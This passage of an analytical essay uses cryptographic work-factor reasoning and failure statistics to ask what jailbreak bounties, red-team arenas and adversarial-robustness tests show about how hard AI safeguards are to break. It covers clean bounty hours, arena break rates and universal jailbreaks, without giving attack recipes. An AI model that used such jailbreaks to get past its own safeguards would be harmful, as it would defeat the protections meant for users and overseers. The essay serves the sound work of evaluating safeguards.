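The 3/T limit also applies when T is measured in operations. Survival alone would support a claim of 2^128-operation security only if attackers had performed 3 × 2^128 operations without success. That is three times as many as it takes to try every 128-bit key, so a plain key search would have succeeded within the first third of them.

Nobody can get close to that number anyway. Carlini guesses that a nation could manage about 2^80 operations. If it used them all on failed attacks against AES, the count would support a work factor of about 2^78.4, nearly 50 bits short of 128.

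Researchers calculate the exponent by counting the keys and working out how much computation it takes to test one. In a passage that Bernstein quotes, NIST estimates a key search on AES-128 at 2^143 logic gates, which implies about 2^15 gates per key. Researchers can check such estimates on small problems with CryptAttackTester, a program Bernstein describes. It predicts how much computation an attack needs and how often it succeeds, then compares those predictions with the results of small runs. Its first release includes attacks on AES-128 and Classic McEliece.

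A work-factor reading therefore needs two parts:

- **A price for the best known attack.** Someone has to work out what that attack costs against the full system, usually by studying how the cost grows as the system gets stronger.
- **Evidence that no cheaper attack exists.** This comes from failed attempts and from proofs that rule out whole classes of attack.

Survival only adds to the evidence that no faster attack exists. If people attack AES for another thirty years without progress, they will have better grounds for believing the figure of 2^126.1, but the figure will not change.

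The amount of computation an attack needs is often uncertain as well. Kyber's designers estimated that the best attack on its smallest version takes 2^151 gates, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 2^135 to 2^165. That range runs from below NIST's benchmark of 2^143 to far above it. NIST later argued that accounting for memory access adds roughly 20 to 40 bits. Researchers who disagree about these numbers still have a specific attack to analyze.

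Claims about learned models usually lack one of the two parts, and sometimes both:

- After a bounty that nobody wins, there is no price, because nobody has an attack on the full safeguard to measure. The clean hours are weak evidence that no cheap attack exists.
- When an expert finds a jailbreak in seven hours, those hours are only an upper limit on the cost of discovery.
- An arena gives a rough price, such as 200 attempts per break for Claude Opus 4.5. It gives no reason to think that better attackers couldn't do it in 20.
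- For an adversarially trained image classifier, there is good evidence that stronger attacks will barely change the score. But on the pictures that still resist, there is no known attack to price.

### Using past failures as a starting point

Past failure rates are a better starting point than treating every possibility as equally likely. By Bernstein's count, cryptanalysts had broken 33 of the 69 first-round post-quantum submissions by November 2023. He lists KINDI as unbroken, so the attack that Fluri and colleagues reported in 2026 raises the total to 34, or 49%.

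Suppose, then, that half of all new schemes have a serious flaw, and that each year cryptanalysts find half of the flaws that remain. After n years, the share of schemes that are flawed but unbroken is ½ × 2^−n, while the share that are sound is still ½. The chance that an unbroken scheme is flawed is therefore

(½ × 2^−n) / (½ × 2^−n + ½) = 1 / (1 + 2^n).

After five years this is 1/33, or 3%. The result depends on all flaws being equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 45% of schemes have an ordinary flaw of this kind and 5% have a hard one that cryptanalysts have only a 5% chance of finding each year.

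| Years unbroken | Chance of a flaw if all are equally easy to find | Chance of a flaw if a few are hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 28 | 1 in 270 million | 2% |

Both columns fit the post-quantum record closely enough, given how few schemes it covers, so it can't show which is more accurate. Of the schemes that were unbroken after 1.1, 2.6 and 4.5 years, cryptanalysts have since broken 25%, 20% and 8%. At the same three points, the model with only ordinary flaws gives 31%, 14% and 4%, and the model with some hard flaws gives 28%, 14% and 5%. But after 28 years, roughly as long as AES has been public, the two models' estimates differ by a factor of about six million.

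Some flaws are very hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Finding SIKE's flaw also depended on a theorem that few cryptographers had thought to use. The right-hand column is therefore the safer guide. It shows that a few percent of doubt remains even after a long record, and that more years reduce it very slowly.

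Bernstein describes a published model that goes further and assumes that every cryptosystem is breakable. Bernstein points out that no result can contradict this model, because any break confirms it and a system that remains unbroken can be said not to have been studied for long enough. The model above has a similar weakness, because one can always add a few flaws that are harder to find than any found so far.

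The initial estimate of how likely a system is to be flawed also has to come from similar systems. Cryptanalysts broke a third of the AES candidates within a year, so the figures for post-quantum schemes are only a rough guide to block ciphers. For chatbot safeguards, the initial estimate should be much higher, because the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. If every safeguard has one, the chance that an unbroken safeguard is flawed stays at 100% however long it survives, and the only uncertainty is how much effort it takes to find the flaw.

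### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/T limit assumes a constant rate of breaks, but Littlewood and colleagues give reasons why the rate might fall or rise. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so later hours should be less productive. But attackers learn from their failures and from each other, which makes later hours more productive. In a password search without repeats, for example, once half of the passwords have failed, each guess is twice as likely to succeed as the first guess was. The two effects may roughly cancel, but nobody knows when they do.

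They did find a constant rate plausible in one case, a long series of attackers who each make a small effort. A bounty looks much like that. In Anthropic's closed bounty, about 183 people worked an average of 26 hours each. The 4,720 clean hours are therefore some evidence about the next hundred people who each try for 26 hours, but much weaker evidence about one person who keeps going for 2,600.

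Attackers are not interchangeable, so their total effort is not all that matters. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that many small attacks are equivalent to a few large ones, and HAWK is a clear counterexample. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model found the attack in 60 hours. If only one in 20 of the closed bounty's hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak, the useful total would be 236 hours. The limit for a capable attacker would then be one break per 79 hours, compared with one per 1,573 if every hour counts.

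**Attackers duplicate each other's work.** Littlewood and colleagues ask whether attackers are all choosing from the same fairly small set of ideas. If each idea came up four times on average, T would be a quarter of the recorded hours. AI attackers may be especially prone to this, because copies of the same model tend to produce similar ideas. Liu and colleagues report that models abandon a route when a published paper describes it as blocked, even if the paper ruled out only one version of it. Anthropic had the same problem with AES. Organizers could reduce the overlap by giving each team a different method to try and by including people from neighboring fields.

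A clean test record is weaker evidence when a system was selected for having one. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a filter for 1,000 hours each, and each has a true rate of three breaks per 1,000 hours. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no breaks, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will show none. If the company releases that version and reports only its clean record, the record does not justify 95% confidence that the true rate is below three breaks per 1,000 hours. The company needs to say how many versions it tested.

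**Nobody knows T.** Cryptanalysts rarely publish failures, so the true effort spent attacking a cipher may be much larger than the published papers suggest. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says that the NSA did substantial private testing of AES. But secret attacks can also succeed, which would make a count of zero breaks wrong. The same post argues that too few people have studied public-key problems, even old ones like factoring, for us to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

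**Repairs restart the count.** One might hope to make up for this by finding and fixing many flaws, but the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose programmers repaired it after each failure:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
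| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so later repairs remove rarer ones. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, and the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the system for a long time afterward. A company that patches its filter after every jailbreak is in the same position, except that its attackers are also improving.

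### When breaks are common

The 3/T limit is no use in an arena, where participants break every model. Arena organizers can more usefully ask whether participants are still discovering new kinds of attack or repeating old ones. Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate to answer this question.

If judges sort all N breaks into kinds, and n₁ of those kinds have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next break will be of a new kind is about n₁/N. This is because n₁ of the N breaks are the only ones of their kind, so if we set aside one break at random, the chance that its kind is missing from the rest is n₁/N.

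In the 2026 Gray Swan contest, about 60 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, or one in 200 attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of them were each the only one of its kind. About one in five further breaks would then be of a new kind, and participants would need about 1,000 attempts to find one. If the share of breaks that were new had fallen from 50% in the first week to 5% in the third, participants would have been running out of ideas. The number of breaks in that contest grew in proportion to attempts, and this estimate would help show how many of them were new.

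The result depends on what counts as a kind. The organizers discarded exact duplicates, so if each wording is its own kind, all 60 breaks are unique and the estimate is 100%. If all hidden instructions are one kind, the estimate is zero. Judges would have to settle the categories before looking at the breaks. They might group attacks by the weakness exploited, so that one repair would stop every attack of the same kind.

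Like the 3/n limit, the estimate holds only for further attacks by similar people using similar methods. It also can't show how harmful a new kind of break will be.

### Conditions for a work-factor reading

No amount of survived attack is enough for a work-factor reading by itself. But one can list what would have to be true in addition, in a form that outsiders could check:

1. Outsiders can confirm that the system people attacked is the system in use.
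2. An attacker has to pay the stated cost again for each new target.
3. Researchers have predicted what it costs to attack one version of the system from results on weaker versions, and a test has come close to the prediction.
4. People who succeeded against weaker versions have failed against the full system, and have published how much effort they spent.
5. When a new kind of attacker arrives, the cost of the best known attack stays above the figure in the claim.

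Researchers have to define "close" in the third condition precisely, such as within a factor of four, before the test.

| Condition | AES-128 | Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model | Anthropic's latest jailbreak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same system in use | yes | yes, if the weights are public | outsiders can't confirm it |
| Cost recurs | yes, for each key | yes, for each picture, but it is tiny | no, people can copy a jailbreak |
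| Cost predicted and tested | yes, for key search on small versions | no | no |
| Competent failures on record | yes, but few record their effort | partly, since most failures go unrecorded | partly, since the hours are public |
| Survives a new kind of attacker | so far | no published test on the leading model | no published test |

The claim for AES-128 is that someone who sees only input and output blocks needs about 2^126 operations to find the key. AES meets most of the conditions for this claim. The main shortfall is that cryptanalysts seldom publish how long they tried before giving up. The new kind of attacker has made one serious attempt, which reached seven rounds but not an eighth. According to *some notes about anthropics new results*, the seven-round attack takes 2^89 operations. A cautious engineer could claim 2^100 for the full cipher, leaving a margin of 26 bits for better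 attacks in the future.

The claim holds only for this use. Designers can also build a hash function from AES-128. With no secret key to find, an attacker looks for two inputs with the same fingerprint. For a 128-bit fingerprint, a general search takes about 2^64 operations. Liu and colleagues report finding such a pair for a seven-round version in 9.17 seconds on a laptop. This shows that a three-round margin against one kind of attack can't be assumed to hold against another, though it doesn't help anyone find a key in ordinary encryption.

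For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, anyone with the weights can confirm which model people attacked, and the published scores for such models have held up well. One condition is still unmet, because we can't predict how much work it would take to fool the model on the images where attacks have so far failed.

Researchers could look for a work factor by running the same attack with 100 steps per picture, then 1,000, up to a million, and recording how many pictures the model misclassifies each time. If the number rose in a regular way, they could predict the next result and test it. If it stopped rising, as Madry's challenges suggest it nearly would, the model would have a well-supported accuracy but still no work factor.

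Anthropic's latest jailbreak filter has the best public record of its kind. Participants attacked it for 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. By the 3/T limit, similar people would find one less than once in about 580 hours, and 580 hours of work costs $145,000 at $250 an hour. Participants in an earlier bounty broke the previous generation of the system, which is some evidence that Anthropic attracts competent attackers. The $145,000 estimate covers finding the first jailbreak, but someone else could then reuse it for almost nothing.

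To meet the second condition, Anthropic would have to make jailbreaks expire. It might detect misuse quickly enough to close each account after a few harmful answers, so that an attacker has to keep buying new accounts. Testers could then measure how many dollars an attacker pays per answer, and how that changes as the company tightens its limits. The figure would be small enough to write as an ordinary number, unlike the work needed to break a cipher, which cryptographers write as a power of two.
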